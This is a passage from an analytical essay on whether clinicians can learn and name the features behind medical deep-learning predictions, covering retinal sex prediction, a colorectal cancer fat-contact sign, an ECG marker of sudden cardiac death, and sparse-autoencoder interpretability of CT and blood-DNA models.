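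The ophthalmologists improved from 51.6% to 65.9% and the others from 52.0% to 66.2%, so years of looking at retinas gave no advantage. Both groups scored higher during practice (74.3% and 80.2%), perhaps because the practice pairs were clearer examples.

Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, a job thought to need long experience. Novices quickly matched the professionals once researchers had explained a simple distinguishing feature to them. Finding the feature may be harder than learning to apply it.

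The trained participants picked the man from a pair 66% of the time, which is comparable to an AUC of 0.66 because AUC measures success at that same task. That is about as good as the team's own network and far worse than Google's 0.97.

The paper suggests that people may have learned everything its network had learned. Equal scores are weak evidence for this, because people and the network could get the same number of answers wrong but make different mistakes. Comparing mistakes pair by pair would be a better test. In Dieck and colleagues' study, people's confidence did not correlate significantly with the network's on photographs they classified correctly.

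That study's online quiz taught people about vessel angles, gave them 50 practice photographs with feedback, and tested them on 50 others. The average score was 54%, and the best participants reached about 70%, while the network's accuracy was 82.9%. Ophthalmologists again did no better than anyone else. The quiz showed one photograph at a time, which is harder than choosing between two. If people's impressions follow a bell curve, 66% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single photographs, which narrows the gap between the two groups of trainees from 12 percentage points to about 7.

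### Better measurements on Kumejima

People can understand a feature and still use it badly, for example by misjudging an angle or giving colour too much weight. Software can measure more consistently, and a statistical model can set the weights.

Yamashita's team has since done this for 1,653 healthy adults aged 40 or older on the Japanese island of Kumejima. It used 42 measurements of colour, vessel angles and the position and shape of the disc, and reached an AUC of 0.804. Named measurements can therefore do much better than people did after 15 minutes of training, so unnamed features don't explain the whole gap between trained people and networks. The comparison is rough because the photographs and the features differ.

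Raising the AUC from 0.804 to 0.97 would take nearly five times as much evidence as the 42 measurements provide. By the formula for adding up cues, an AUC of 0.804 means that men and women are about 1.2 standard deviations apart, and 0.97 means about 2.7. This separation grows only with the square root of the number of independent cues. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) still describes the features behind the network's success as "elusive".

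The team combined its 42 measurements into a "fundus sex index", which runs from 0 for the most masculine retinas to 1 for the most feminine. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* links more masculine retinas to longer eyes in both men and women. Eye length may help explain the difference in colour between men's and women's retinas, but it cannot explain the difference in the position of the vessels. Men's eyes are longer on average, and the main vessels tend to run closer to the fovea in longer eyes, yet men's vessels run further from it.

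The best evidence that the measured differences are biological comes from schoolchildren. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that the measurements' success at telling boys from girls rose from 56.3% at an average age of eight and a half to 73.1% three years later. Yamashita and colleagues suggest that sex hormones may be responsible. General growth could also explain the rise, but a camera quirk is unlikely to.

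The index's links to disease are much weaker. Women with high blood pressure or diabetes had slightly more feminine retinas, but only 27 of the women had diabetes. When the team put all the factors into one statistical model, only sex was significantly related to the index.

### A warning sign in bowel cancer

Pathologists have had more success with a network that predicts survival from colorectal cancer. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021), from Google and the Medical University of Graz in Austria, describes how the network was developed on slides from 3,652 patients with stage II or III cancer. In two other groups of patients, it predicted death from the cancer within five years with AUCs of 0.698 and 0.686. Nine facts that doctors already record, such as the tumour's grade and whether it had reached the lymph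 nodes, explained only 18% of the variation in the network's scores.

To explain more of the variation in the risk scores, the team used a second network, which measures how alike two images look, to sort small squares of tumour slide into 200 groups. Ten groups explained about 60% of the variation, and all 200 explained 73% to 80%. The group with the highest risk scores showed small clumps of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. The team named this the tumour adipose feature.

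A computer's count of this one feature predicted death with AUCs of 0.661 and 0.682, nearly as well as the whole network. People could also recognise the feature after seeing examples. Two pathologists and three people from outside the specialty sorted 200 squares with 87.0% to 95.5% accuracy, and the pathologists did no better than the others.

*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) then tested whether pathologists could use the feature on whole cases. Two pathologists studied examples, discussed them and practised on local cases. They then scored slides from 258 patients in Monza, Italy, without knowing who had died. They agreed on 72% of cases when choosing among four grades, and on 90% when judging only whether the feature was widespread. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance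 and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.69 for the second task. Earlier studies reported a kappa of only 0.23 to 0.28 for tumour cells in small vessels, which pathologists routinely look for on the same kind of slide.

Patients in whom the feature was widespread died at 1.87 times the rate of those without it, after adjustment for cancer stage. Smaller amounts showed no clear link to the death rate. The pathologists had planned to count the feature as present if it appeared in several places or was widespread, and by that rule the death rate was 1.55 times as high. Counted that way, the feature did not significantly predict deaths from the cancer itself, but there were only 36 such deaths.

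Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) calls this the first demonstration, to its authors' knowledge, that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning. The feature's novelty is debatable, because pathologists in Germany had independently described a very similar sign from their own work at the microscope. They call it SARIFA, for "stroma areactive invasion front areas", and it consists of tumour cells in direct contact with fat, with no scar-like tissue or immune cells between them.

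*Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) compared the machine's feature with the pathologists' definition, which was direct contact between tumour and fat. Of 175 published squares with the machine's feature, 66.9% showed direct contact, while none of the 125 squares without the feature did. Among patients whose tumours had no direct contact with fat, the machine's feature was not significantly linked to worse survival. The pathologists' definition may therefore isolate the part of the feature that is linked to survival, though this comparison covered only 138 patients.

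The overlap weakens Google's claim of novelty but is good evidence that the network found something biological, since the pathologists identified a similar feature without it. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, pooled results from 5,932 patients. Those whose tumours touched fat died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of the others. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, a 2026 study of more than 4,000 patients, found that such tumours were more common among patients with high-risk deep-learning scores.

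### Why one network kept its lead

People learned something useful in both cases, but a large gap in performance remained only for the retinal networks. The cancer network's AUC was just 0.004 to 0.037 higher than that of the tumour adipose feature, while the AUC of Google's retinal network is about 0.17 higher than that of the 42 Kumejima measurements.

One reason is that the cancer network was not very accurate. Survival depends on treatment, age and other illnesses as well as the tumour, so the network's lead was smaller and there was less to explain. The feature is also easy to see, and pathologists already had words for its parts. By contrast, each known sex difference in the retina is slight, and a doctor has to notice several and weigh them together.

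Success in teaching doctors a feature is therefore a poor measure of how well anyone understands the network. An ophthalmologist who can pick the man's photograph from a pair 66% of the time has learned a real skill, but still has little idea how a network gets 97% of the pairs right.

### Does learning from examples count as naming?

Both training programmes combined descriptions with examples, so it is unclear which helped. The five verified retinal differences should give an AUC of 0.62 to 0.65, slightly below the 0.66 that people reached. People may have learned something from practice that was not in the presentation, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance in a test with 100 pairs.

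Examples are arguably part of any medical name. Doctors learn to recognise "poorly differentiated" tumour cells by seeing many of them, and they still find the term meaningful even though a dictionary definition is not enough. If a name had to work from a description alone, the tumour adipose feature would not yet qualify, because everyone who scored it saw sample images first. The German definition comes closer to meeting that standard because it gives a rule, which requires at least one tumour gland, or five tumour cells, to be beside fat with nothing in between.

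Someone who learns only by being told whether each answer is right may, like a network, pick up any cue that works, including eye make-up or a quirk of the camera, without being able to report it. Two trainees could agree perfectly because they had both learned the same shortcut. If someone can describe the feature, a sceptic can measure it in photographs from another clinic and ask whether it makes biological sense.

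Training by example is still worth doing, because people who can perform the task can compare notes about what they look for.

### Finding out what the remaining lead consists of

An easy first experiment would separate the effect of describing the five features from the effect of practice. Researchers could give one group only the description, another only practice on examples with feedback, a third both, and a fourth neither. If practice alone worked as well as both together, the description would have added little.

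Researchers could study the network's lead by pairing men and women whose retinas match on all 42 Kumejima measurements and checking how often a strong network still picks the man. If the network uses those measurements plus other, independent cues, the formula predicts that its AUC would fall only from 0.97 to about 0.95. A much larger fall would mean that the known measurements, or things closely tied to them, matter more than they seem to.

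Researchers could then use the same matched pairs to find out why people miss the rest. Volunteers would practise on thousands of pairs with feedback. If they improved, that would show that people can see the difference, and the volunteers could try to describe it. If they did not, researchers could exaggerate the difference with an image generator, as Lang and colleagues did with StylEx, and show the pairs again. If the difference then became obvious, it would have been too faint to see before. If the volunteers still saw nothing consistent, it would be more plausible that the network adds up many weak cues.

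Some of the lead may also come from anatomy that a photograph records only indirectly. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that Munk's team predicted sex with an AUC of 0.80 from photographs but 0.90 from three-dimensional scans, which show the layers of the retina. Researchers could photograph and scan the same eyes, then check whether the thickness of some layer accounts for the network's scores on the photographs. If it did, they could name the feature, and any clinic with a scanner could measure it, even if no ophthalmologist ever learned to see it in a photograph.

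## How much of the model a named feature explains: a new marker of sudden cardiac death

Researchers can name a feature, measure it in thousands of patients and still leave most of a network's accuracy unexplained. The best-documented case is a network that predicts sudden cardiac death. *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* (Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network led the researchers to a visible mark on the electrocardiogram (ECG) that, as far as they know, nobody had reported before. *Nature* also published the reviewers' reports and the team's replies, which show how well the mark alone predicts death.

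Sudden cardiac death usually happens when the heart's lower chambers start beating too fast or too chaotically to pump blood. An implanted defibrillator can detect and stop such a rhythm, but deciding who needs one is hard. Doctors mostly rely on an ultrasound measurement of the ejection fraction and treat 35% or less as the warning sign. But most people who die suddenly never had this measured, and two-thirds of the defibrillators implanted because of a low reading never deliver a life-saving shock.

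### Forty per cent of the patients under lock

The team obtained all 441,614 ECGs recorded in the Swedish region of Halland from 2010 to 2016, except those of 12 patients who opted out, and linked them to death certificates. It counted a death as sudden if the cause was cardiac or ill-defined and the patient died outside hospital or within 24 hours of admission.

Before any analysis, the researchers locked away the data of a random 40% of patients. They trained and tested the network on the other 60%, and the reviewers read a paper based on those results. Once *Nature* had provisionally accepted the paper, the team retrained the network on the whole 60% and applied it to the locked data without further changes. This precaution matters because a team that tries many versions of a network on the same patients may choose one that fits them by luck. Ludwig and Mullainathan had taken the same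 precaution with their court cases, and Mullainathan is an author of both studies.

The main results cover 113,072 ECGs from 35,417 patients who were under 80 and had no defibrillator. The model's AUC for predicting sudden death within a year was 0.872 (margin of error 0.843 to 0.899). A standard ten-year risk score for heart disease had an AUC of 0.697 on the same task, though it wasn't designed to predict sudden death.

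The team based its cutoff on six trials of defibrillators, in which the median rate of sudden death among patients without the device was 4.9% a year. It defined the high-risk group as the largest group whose rate was at least that high even at the bottom of its margin of error. This group contained 2.2% of the ECGs, and 7.0% of those were followed by a sudden death within a year. Patients with a low ejection fraction accounted for 1.9% of the ECGs, and the figure for those was 4.6%.

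The ultrasound measure had not flagged 86.1% of the high-risk group. Many of these patients had never had the scan, since only 22.5% of the sample had a recorded ejection fraction. But the network found a high-risk group even among patients whose ejection fraction was known and normal, and that group's rate of sudden death was 6.4%.

One patient, a 75-year-old woman, came to hospital after several spells of lightheadedness. Doctors found a dangerous heart rhythm, but her ejection fraction was normal and her arteries were clear. She died suddenly while waiting for a defibrillator. The network would have flagged her ECG from a routine visit four months before she came to hospital.

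The network still misses most sudden deaths. If 7.0% of people in the top 2.2% of predicted risk die suddenly, compared with 0.6% of the whole sample, this high-risk group accounts for only about a quarter of the sudden deaths. The sample also leaves out people over 80, who account for about three-quarters of all sudden cardiac deaths in the region's data.

### Results from San Diego and Taipei

Obermeyer and colleagues then ran the network, without retraining it, on patients from a health system in San Diego and a hospital in Taipei. The San Diego records did not include causes of death, so the team tested whether the network could predict the two rhythms that cause most sudden deaths, ventricular fibrillation and ventricular tachycardia.

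| Patients | Outcome | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden | sudden cardiac death | 0.872 |
| Sweden | dangerous rhythm | 0.717 |
| United States | dangerous rhythm | 0.822 |
| Taiwan | cardiac arrest caused by a dangerous rhythm | 0.767 |
| Taiwan | cardiac arrest with another cause | 0.582 |

Networks rarely perform better in another country than in the one where they were developed. The researchers think American hospitals record these rhythms more completely, partly because insurers pay more when they are present. At the same predicted risk, American patients were six times as likely as Swedish ones to have such a rhythm in their records. The American ECGs came from a different manufacturer's system, so a quirk of the Swedish equipment is unlikely to explain the network's performance.

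The last row of the table is a negative control. A network that had only learned to recognise very ill people should also have predicted arrests caused by lung or brain disease. This network predicted those arrests only slightly better than chance. This is good evidence that the score is related to the heart's rhythm, although the Taiwanese data included only 96 arrests caused by rhythm problems.

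### Turning a low-risk heartbeat into a high-risk one

To find out which features the network was using, the team combined it with an autoencoder. The procedure is similar to morphing mugshots, but it morphs heartbeats instead of faces.

1. The researchers cut the ten-second recordings into single heartbeats, each seen in all twelve leads, and trained a new version of the risk network on them.
2. They trained the autoencoder to describe each heartbeat with 512 numbers.
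3. They picked 56 real heartbeats at random and converted each into its 512 numbers.
4. A program calculated how the predicted risk would change if each number changed slightly, then moved all the numbers a small step in the direction that raised the risk.
5. The autoencoder redrew the heartbeat from the new numbers, and the program started again from there. It stopped when the predicted risk reached the 90th percentile, or after 2,000 rounds.

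This produces a series of drawings that begins with a patient's own heartbeat and ends with a riskier version of it. As with the faces, this removes most differences unrelated to the prediction. The changes were harder to see when the team compared people who had died suddenly with everyone else.

Cardiologists were already familiar with most of the changes. The overall direction of the heart's electrical activity rotated to the left, which doctors call left axis deviation. This often means the signal is blocked in one of the fine branches that carry it through the lower left chamber. The direction also rotated towards the back. Doctors associate both rotations with heart disease caused by poor blood supply.

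The new change was in lead aVL, which views the heart from the direction of the left shoulder. In the low-risk heartbeat, the tall spike of the QRS complex drops steeply and ends with a sharp dip below the baseline. In the high-risk version, the downstroke is slurred, meaning that it flattens out gradually, and the dip is gone. A saliency map also highlighted this part of the heartbeat but did not show what mattered about it.

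The researchers judged these drawings themselves, whereas Ludwig and Mullainathan had asked strangers to describe the faces. A reviewer asked whether the change in aVL appeared every time. According to the *Peer Review File*, the team replied that it had run the procedure several times and that aVL consistently stood out most to the eye. That is weaker evidence than agreement among people who don't know what they are meant to find, so the case for the slur depends on measurements in real patients.

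### Putting a number on the slur

Obermeyer and colleagues measured two properties of the downstroke between the top of the spike and the end of the QRS complex. If *v*ₜ is the voltage at reading *t*, and the stretch contains *N* readings, then approximately:

steepness = (1/*N*) Σ |*v*ₜ₊₁ − *v*ₜ|

bend = (1/*N*) Σ |*v*ₜ₊₁ − 2*v*ₜ + *v*ₜ₋₁|

Steepness is the average change in voltage from one reading to the next, and bend is the average change in slope. A slurred downstroke has low values for both.

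This gives the slur a name in the full sense, since anyone with a digital ECG can calculate it without the network. That is useful because the team has not released the network's internal numbers. The team told a disappointed reviewer that it was unsure how European data protection law would apply to those numbers, but that other researchers could at least check the slur.

Patients with lower values were more likely to die suddenly, even after the team adjusted for heart rate, the standard intervals and the direction of the electrical activity. In the earlier Swedish data, a fall of one standard deviation in steepness was associated with a rise of about 0.10 percentage points in the risk of sudden death within a year, against an average risk of 0.52%. The comparable figure for left axis deviation, which cardiologists have used for decades, was about 0.08 points, so the new sign adds about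 as much.

The evidence for bend is weaker. The paper describes the results as significant in both Sweden and the United States, but in a table the team sent to the reviewers, bend in aVL was not significantly related to sudden death in Sweden after the adjustments. In Taiwan, the estimates for the slur were similar in size but not significant. With so few cases, that is hardly evidence against the slur, but the Taiwanese data support the network's score without confirming the slur.

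### The gap between the slur and the network

One reviewer called the change in aVL "striking and almost startling" and asked how much of the network's performance came from that lead. The team calculated steepness and bend in every lead and trained twelve new networks on one lead each. All these figures come from the version the reviewers saw, in which the full network had an AUC of 0.84.

| Predictor | AUC | Sudden deaths within a year in its riskiest 1.8% |
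| --- | --- | --- |
| Steepness in aVL | 0.58 | 1.4% |
| Bend in aVL | 0.58 | 1.6% |
| Bend in lead III | 0.63 | 1.2% |
| Bend in lead V5 | 0.62 | 1.6% |
| Network given only aVL | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| Network given only V5 | 0.82 | 4.7% |
| Full network | 0.84 | 6.1% |

The slur is a weak predictor on its own. Sudden death followed ECGs with the lowest bend in aVL about three times as often as it followed the average ECG, while the network's riskiest group had almost twelve times the average rate. A doctor using only the slur could not find a group with the 4.9% annual risk that the team considered high enough for a defibrillator.

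The researchers had also expected aVL to matter more than it did. They told the reviewer that the differences in that lead looked very striking, but that it was "only slightly more quantitatively important" than others. Leads III and V5 had slightly higher AUCs than aVL. The missing dip in aVL is easy to see, but that is a poor guide to how much it predicts.

Obermeyer and colleagues take the spread of the signal across leads as a hint that something is happening throughout the heart muscle. They may be right, but even a local problem could show up in several leads, because their recordings overlap heavily. Every lead records the whole heart from its own angle, and the voltage in aVL is by definition half the difference between leads I and III.

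The formula for adding up many weak cues gives a rough idea of the size of the gap. If *n* independent features, each as strong as the slur, together matched the full network, then

*n* = (Φ⁻¹(0.84) / Φ⁻¹(0.58))² ≈ (0.994 / 0.202)² ≈ 24

where Φ⁻¹ converts an AUC back into a distance on the bell curve. For the network that received only aVL, the answer is about 16. So much of what the slur fails to capture is in the same lead.

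The figure of 24 depends on the assumptions that each feature follows a bell curve with the same spread among people who die suddenly and people who don't, that all the features are equally strong, and that the network only adds them up. The AUC of 0.58 for steepness is also uncertain, with a margin of error from 0.56 to 0.61. An AUC of 0.56 would require 43 features, and one of 0.61 would require 13. Nine would be enough if each were as strong as bend in lead III.

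Independence is the least realistic assumption, since all the features come from the same heart. If every pair had a correlation of 0.02, it would take about 46 features. If the correlation were above about 0.04, no number of features would be enough.

Some of the 24 would already have names, such as left axis deviation and perhaps heart rate and the width of the QRS complex. A good next step would be to put the slur and all the standard measurements into one statistical model and compare its AUC with the network's.

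Ludwig and Mullainathan's way of dividing up an AUC would attribute 0.08 / 0.34, or about 24%, of the network's signal to the slur. The formula gives a smaller share, 1/24, or about 4%. The two differ because the first few features raise an AUC much faster than later ones do. If the assumptions are roughly right, the 4% is a better guide to how much work remains.

By either measure, the slur explains far less of its network than the clumps of tumour cells beside fat explain of theirs. The clumps predicted survival from bowel cancer with an AUC within 0.04 of their network's.

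### New knowledge, or a small part of the answer?

A second reviewer praised the study for deriving "new, human interpretable knowledge" from deep learning. The biomedical engineer Changxin Lai, who reviewed the paper and wrote a commentary on it for *Nature*, takes a similar view. Lai told Scientific American that generations of cardiologists had carefully studied this kind of data (*AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*). Lai argues in the commentary that deep learning, with the right tools, can move "towards scientific discovery" (quoted in Dockrill, 2026, *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death*).

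A sceptic could answer that the network predicts sudden death well but the slur does not. The paper calls both the network's score and the slur a "biomarker", so readers could easily assume that the slur identified the group with a 7.0% risk of sudden death, when it was the network that did. If the aim was to explain the network, the study is only a start.

The team conceded most of this in its reply to the reviewer. It wrote that steepness and bend are a simple stand-in for the shape in the drawings, and that this shape is only part of what the network uses. The researchers highlight the slur to generate hypotheses about the heart and don't rely on it for prediction.

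That defence is reasonable, because a weak predictor can still point to an important cause. As the reviewers say, the slur appears to be new and people can measure it, but the sceptic is right that most of the network's advantage still comes from features no one has named.

The reply also suggests that crude measurement could explain part of the gap. Cardiologists could grade the slur by eye in a few thousand ECGs, without knowing who had died, to see whether their grades predict better than the two formulas. Researchers could also add the slur to low-risk heartbeats, without changing anything else, and measure how much the network's score rises. They could then repeat the morphing with the slur held fixed, as Ludwig and Mullainathan did with grooming, to look for the next feature.

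### From the slur to scarred heart muscle

Obermeyer and colleagues base their hypothesis on the slur's position at the end of the QRS complex, which suggests that the electrical wave starts out orderly and becomes more disorganised as it crosses the heart. They imagine a flat sheet of heart muscle with small obstacles scattered at random. Each obstacle splits the wave, and the pieces spread in different directions. A lead aligned with the original wave would record less and less of it, so the trace would tail off gradually.

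Fibrosis, a build-up of collagen between muscle cells, could create the obstacles, because collagen does not conduct electricity. Fibrosis could also explain the left axis deviation. The branch whose failure causes the deviation is the thinnest, so scattered damage can interrupt it most easily. Other researchers had already proposed that fibrosis causes sudden death.

The team made a preliminary check using heart MRI scans from the small number of its patients who had them. Reviewers who did not know the patients' predicted risk found subtle, widespread signs of probable fibrosis significantly more often in the riskiest 10%. The cardiologists who had originally received the high-risk patients' scans did not mention fibrosis in their notes.

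This check compared patients by the network's score, not by the slur. The slur accounts for so little of the score that the scans could show more fibrosis in high-risk patients without showing that fibrosis causes the slur. The check also included only patients whose doctors had a reason to order a heart MRI. And MRI often misses the fine, widespread fibrosis that the hypothesis requires.

A biopsy study could directly test whether the slur is linked to fibrosis. Researchers would measure the slur in people whose heart tissue is available, perhaps from surgery or autopsy, and measure the collagen in that tissue under a microscope. If people with a strong slur had no more fibrosis than others of the same age with similar heart disease, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. If they had more, researchers would still need to show that the fibrosis causes the dangerous rhythms.

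### Would defibrillators help these patients?

Some patients in the Swedish data already had defibrillators. Among those with high-risk ECGs, sudden deaths were 54.4% lower than the team's statistical model predicted. For patients with a low ejection fraction, the same method gave a reduction of 67.5%, which is within the range found in randomised trials. This agreement makes the method more believable, but doctors had chosen who got the devices rather than assigning them at random.

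The figures for death from any cause are a reason for caution. High-risk patients with defibrillators had a death rate 12.6 percentage points below the prediction, even though only about 7% of the high-risk group died suddenly. Some deaths from dangerous rhythms may have been recorded under other causes, but part of the difference probably arises because doctors seldom implant a defibrillator in someone who is already dying of another disease.

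The same analysis implies that more than a third of high-risk patients without a defibrillator die within a year, and that only about one in five of these deaths is sudden. A defibrillator therefore cannot help most of the patients who die.

Only a randomised trial can show whether the network picks out people whom a defibrillator would save. Even a sensible way of choosing patients can disappoint, as it did in the recent CMR GUIDE trial. The trial gave defibrillators to half of about 350 people who had an only moderately low ejection fraction but visible scars on a heart MRI. Selvanayagam (2026), in *CMR GUIDE Misses Primary Endpoint, Indicates Possible Cardiac Death Reduction With ICDs*, reports that after a median of 6.3 years, 14 people with defibrillators and 16 without had died suddenly or had a serious rhythm problem. Three people with defibrillators died suddenly, compared with ten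 without, but overall death rates were similar.

A trial of patients the network rates as high-risk could produce a result faster. If 7.0% died suddenly each year, a comparison group the size of CMR GUIDE's would have about 12 sudden deaths in the first year, while CMR GUIDE's had ten over the whole trial. The researchers would have to exclude people likely to die soon of something else, which might lower the rate of sudden death.

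Sumeet Chugh, a cardiologist at Cedars-Sinai who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that "much more research" is needed before doctors use such findings to choose patients for defibrillators. Obermeyer agrees that nobody should get a defibrillator because of the network's score alone, and suggests using the score to decide who needs further tests. HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026) reports that a follow-up project will notify patients with high-risk ECGs and offer them a patch that monitors the heart continuously.

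The results may not apply to young people. Tardo and Sharma (2026), in *Cardiac screening in the young for the detection of cardiovascular disease*, point out that sudden death is much rarer before 35 and usually comes from inherited conditions, whereas most large ECG studies have involved disease acquired later in life. Athletes' hearts also produce unusual but harmless ECGs that a network could mistake for disease.

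A successful defibrillator trial would justify using the network, but researchers would learn little about the slur unless they also measured it in every patient. They could then check whether defibrillators helped people with a marked slur more than people with the same risk score and a sharp downstroke. If they did, the slur would be useful for choosing treatment even though it predicts few of the deaths.

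## Whether features can be read from inside a model

Obermeyer and colleagues found the slur by altering heartbeats and measuring how the network's score responded. Researchers can also leave the input unchanged and examine the numbers a network calculates on the way to its score. If they could split those numbers into separate features, they could list the features available to the network, including ones nobody had thought to vary.

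Merlin, a foundation model for CT scans, turns each scan into an embedding, a list of 2,048 numbers. Looking at these numbers one by one seldom helps identify the model's features. A single number might rise with a fatty liver, a hip replacement and old age, because training rewards any useful combination of numbers and doesn't separate different findings. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to represent the embedding as many candidate features, only a few of which are active for any one scan.

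### From an embedding to a labelled feature

In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for early signs of disease in 41,628 patients who had abdominal CT scans. They trained three autoencoders, one each on embeddings of the scans, the radiologists' written reports, and the laboratory results.

1. A program standardises every number in the embedding by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Call the result *x*.
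2. An encoder calculates a score for each of 8,192 possible features: *z* = *xW* + *b*.
3. The program keeps the 40 highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
4. A decoder rebuilds the embedding from those 40 scores: *x̂* = *z*₄₀*V* + *c*.

Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to minimise ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt embedding. Without the limit of 40, the autoencoder could copy the embedding and leave its contents mixed together. The limit favours features that stand for something distinct, because the error is lowest when a short list of features describes each scan well. The ECG autoencoders, by contrast, used all their factors for every heartbeat.

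A feature does not necessarily match one medical sign. Sparse autoencoders tend to split broad findings into narrow ones, so Holland's team also made theirs rebuild each embedding from only the first 128, 512 or 2,048 features, which pushes broad findings to the front of the list. Even so, at least seven of the laboratory features involve low levels of the blood protein albumin, so the number of features is not the number of separate discoveries.

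At this stage a feature has only a code, such as I87. To label it, the team took 20 patients at random from the quarter in whom the feature was most active, and 20 in whom it was inactive. A language model received the patients' radiology reports or laboratory results and wrote a sentence describing what set the active group apart. The team then gave the model that sentence and the shuffled records of 40 new patients, half from each group, and asked it to sort them. A label passed if the model sorted at least 75% of the patients correctly.

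Luck explains very few of the passes. Someone who divided 40 patients into two groups of 20 at random would get 30 or more right about once in 500 tries, so random guessing would produce about one pass across the 397 features the team labelled. But a label can pass with ten of the 40 patients in the wrong group. The instructions also let the language model join findings with "or". For example, one laboratory feature's label is "elevated neutrophils or monocytes", which are two kinds of white blood cell.

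### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

The best-known attempt to find a disease marker this way came in January 2026 from Prima Mente, which develops blood tests for brain diseases, and Goodfire, which sells tools for interpreting AI models. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the company studied Pleiades, Prima Mente's foundation model.

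Dying cells release DNA into the blood, where it circulates as short fragments. Pleiades takes in the sequence of each fragment and the positions of its methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes a cell uses. To detect Alzheimer's disease, Prima Mente trained a classifier on Pleiades' embeddings of blood DNA from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. The classifier combines the embeddings of a person's fragments within each of several hundred regions of the genome, then combines the results from all the regions into one score.

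Goodfire expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's. It first trained probes, small models that recover a known property from the embeddings, and these recovered both methylation and fragment length accurately. As Glocker and colleagues showed for race in X-ray networks, this proves that the embeddings contain the information, but not that the classifier uses it. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder and calculated how much the classifier's output depended on each of the autoencoder's features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

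Fragment length has a known physical basis. DNA in a cell winds around protein spools to form nucleosomes. About 147 base pairs (units of DNA length) wrap around each spool, and about 20 more sit beside it. The spools shield the DNA from the enzymes that cut it. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* reports that the most common fragment length in blood plasma is about 167 base pairs. A change in length could therefore reflect a change in how cells die or how enzymes cut their DNA.

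Goodfire also plotted the embeddings and found that they form a U-shaped curve as length increases. It took the curve's shape as a clue to which lengths matter for Pleiades. This evidence is hard to assess because the write-up says in one place that the curvature is lowest at 167 base pairs and in another that it is highest there.

### A model that uses only length

Next, Goodfire checked whether fragment length could detect the disease without Pleiades. It calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions, which gave 2,478 candidates for 81 people. With so many candidates, some will track the disease by luck, so Goodfire kept only the 11 that it selected in at least 90 of 100 random resamples of the data. Resampling gives limited protection, since a coincidence among the 81 people will recur in most resamples. The better test used 25 people from a separate cohort.

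| Measurements used | AUC | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Length probably carries some information about the disease, but the margins overlap so much that a sample of 25 people cannot show that length works better than methylation. The rise to 0.84 in the last row is a little odd, because two additions this weak should barely move the AUC from 0.78 under the formula for combining independent cues. They may help in some other way, such as by correcting errors in the length measurements, but the rise could easily be chance.

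It is unknown how much of Pleiades' accuracy is due to length. Goodfire's text gives no AUC for Pleiades on the same 25 people. The trade publication GEN reports an 89% "success rate" for Pleiades, or 97% when combined with protein markers, but those figures cover Alzheimer's and Parkinson's together and are not AUCs. Goodfire also seems to have trained the length model on the patients' diagnoses rather than on Pleiades' scores. If so, the two models could give similar diagnoses while relying on different information, as with Delavari and colleagues' retinal features.

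A version of the simple classifier failed to detect Parkinson's disease, with an AUC of 0.51. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. That may be right, but a classifier can also fail on a new dataset because another laboratory handled the blood samples differently.

### How new the finding is

Cancer researchers have studied fragment length for more than a decade. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2012 patent based on shorter fragments in cancer patients. It also describes a small 2020 study of Alzheimer's disease, in which patients had about as much DNA in their blood as healthy older people but less of it in fragments of around 166 and 500 base pairs. Goodfire's title therefore overstates the novelty. Goodfire's contribution was to use a model's internal activity to pick length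 out of many possible signals, and then measure it region by region.

An ordinary comparison of fragment length could easily miss the effect. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* compared 35 patients with 35 controls and found median lengths of 167 and 165 base pairs, not a significant difference. This doesn't contradict Goodfire, whose measurements rank the regions within each person and so don't depend on that person's overall average.

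Nobody appears to have tested Goodfire's 11 measurements on another group of patients. The broader idea has some independent support. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, a public dataset record, states that fragment patterns detected Alzheimer's disease in a study of 645 people, but gives no accuracy. *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases* (Annapragada, Foda and colleagues, 2026) found altered fragments in a range of conditions. The two projects have almost identical group sizes and probably share patients, so they should not count as two confirmations. Several of Annapragada's co-authors own stock in Delfi Diagnostics, according to disclosures published by the American Society of Clinical Oncology.

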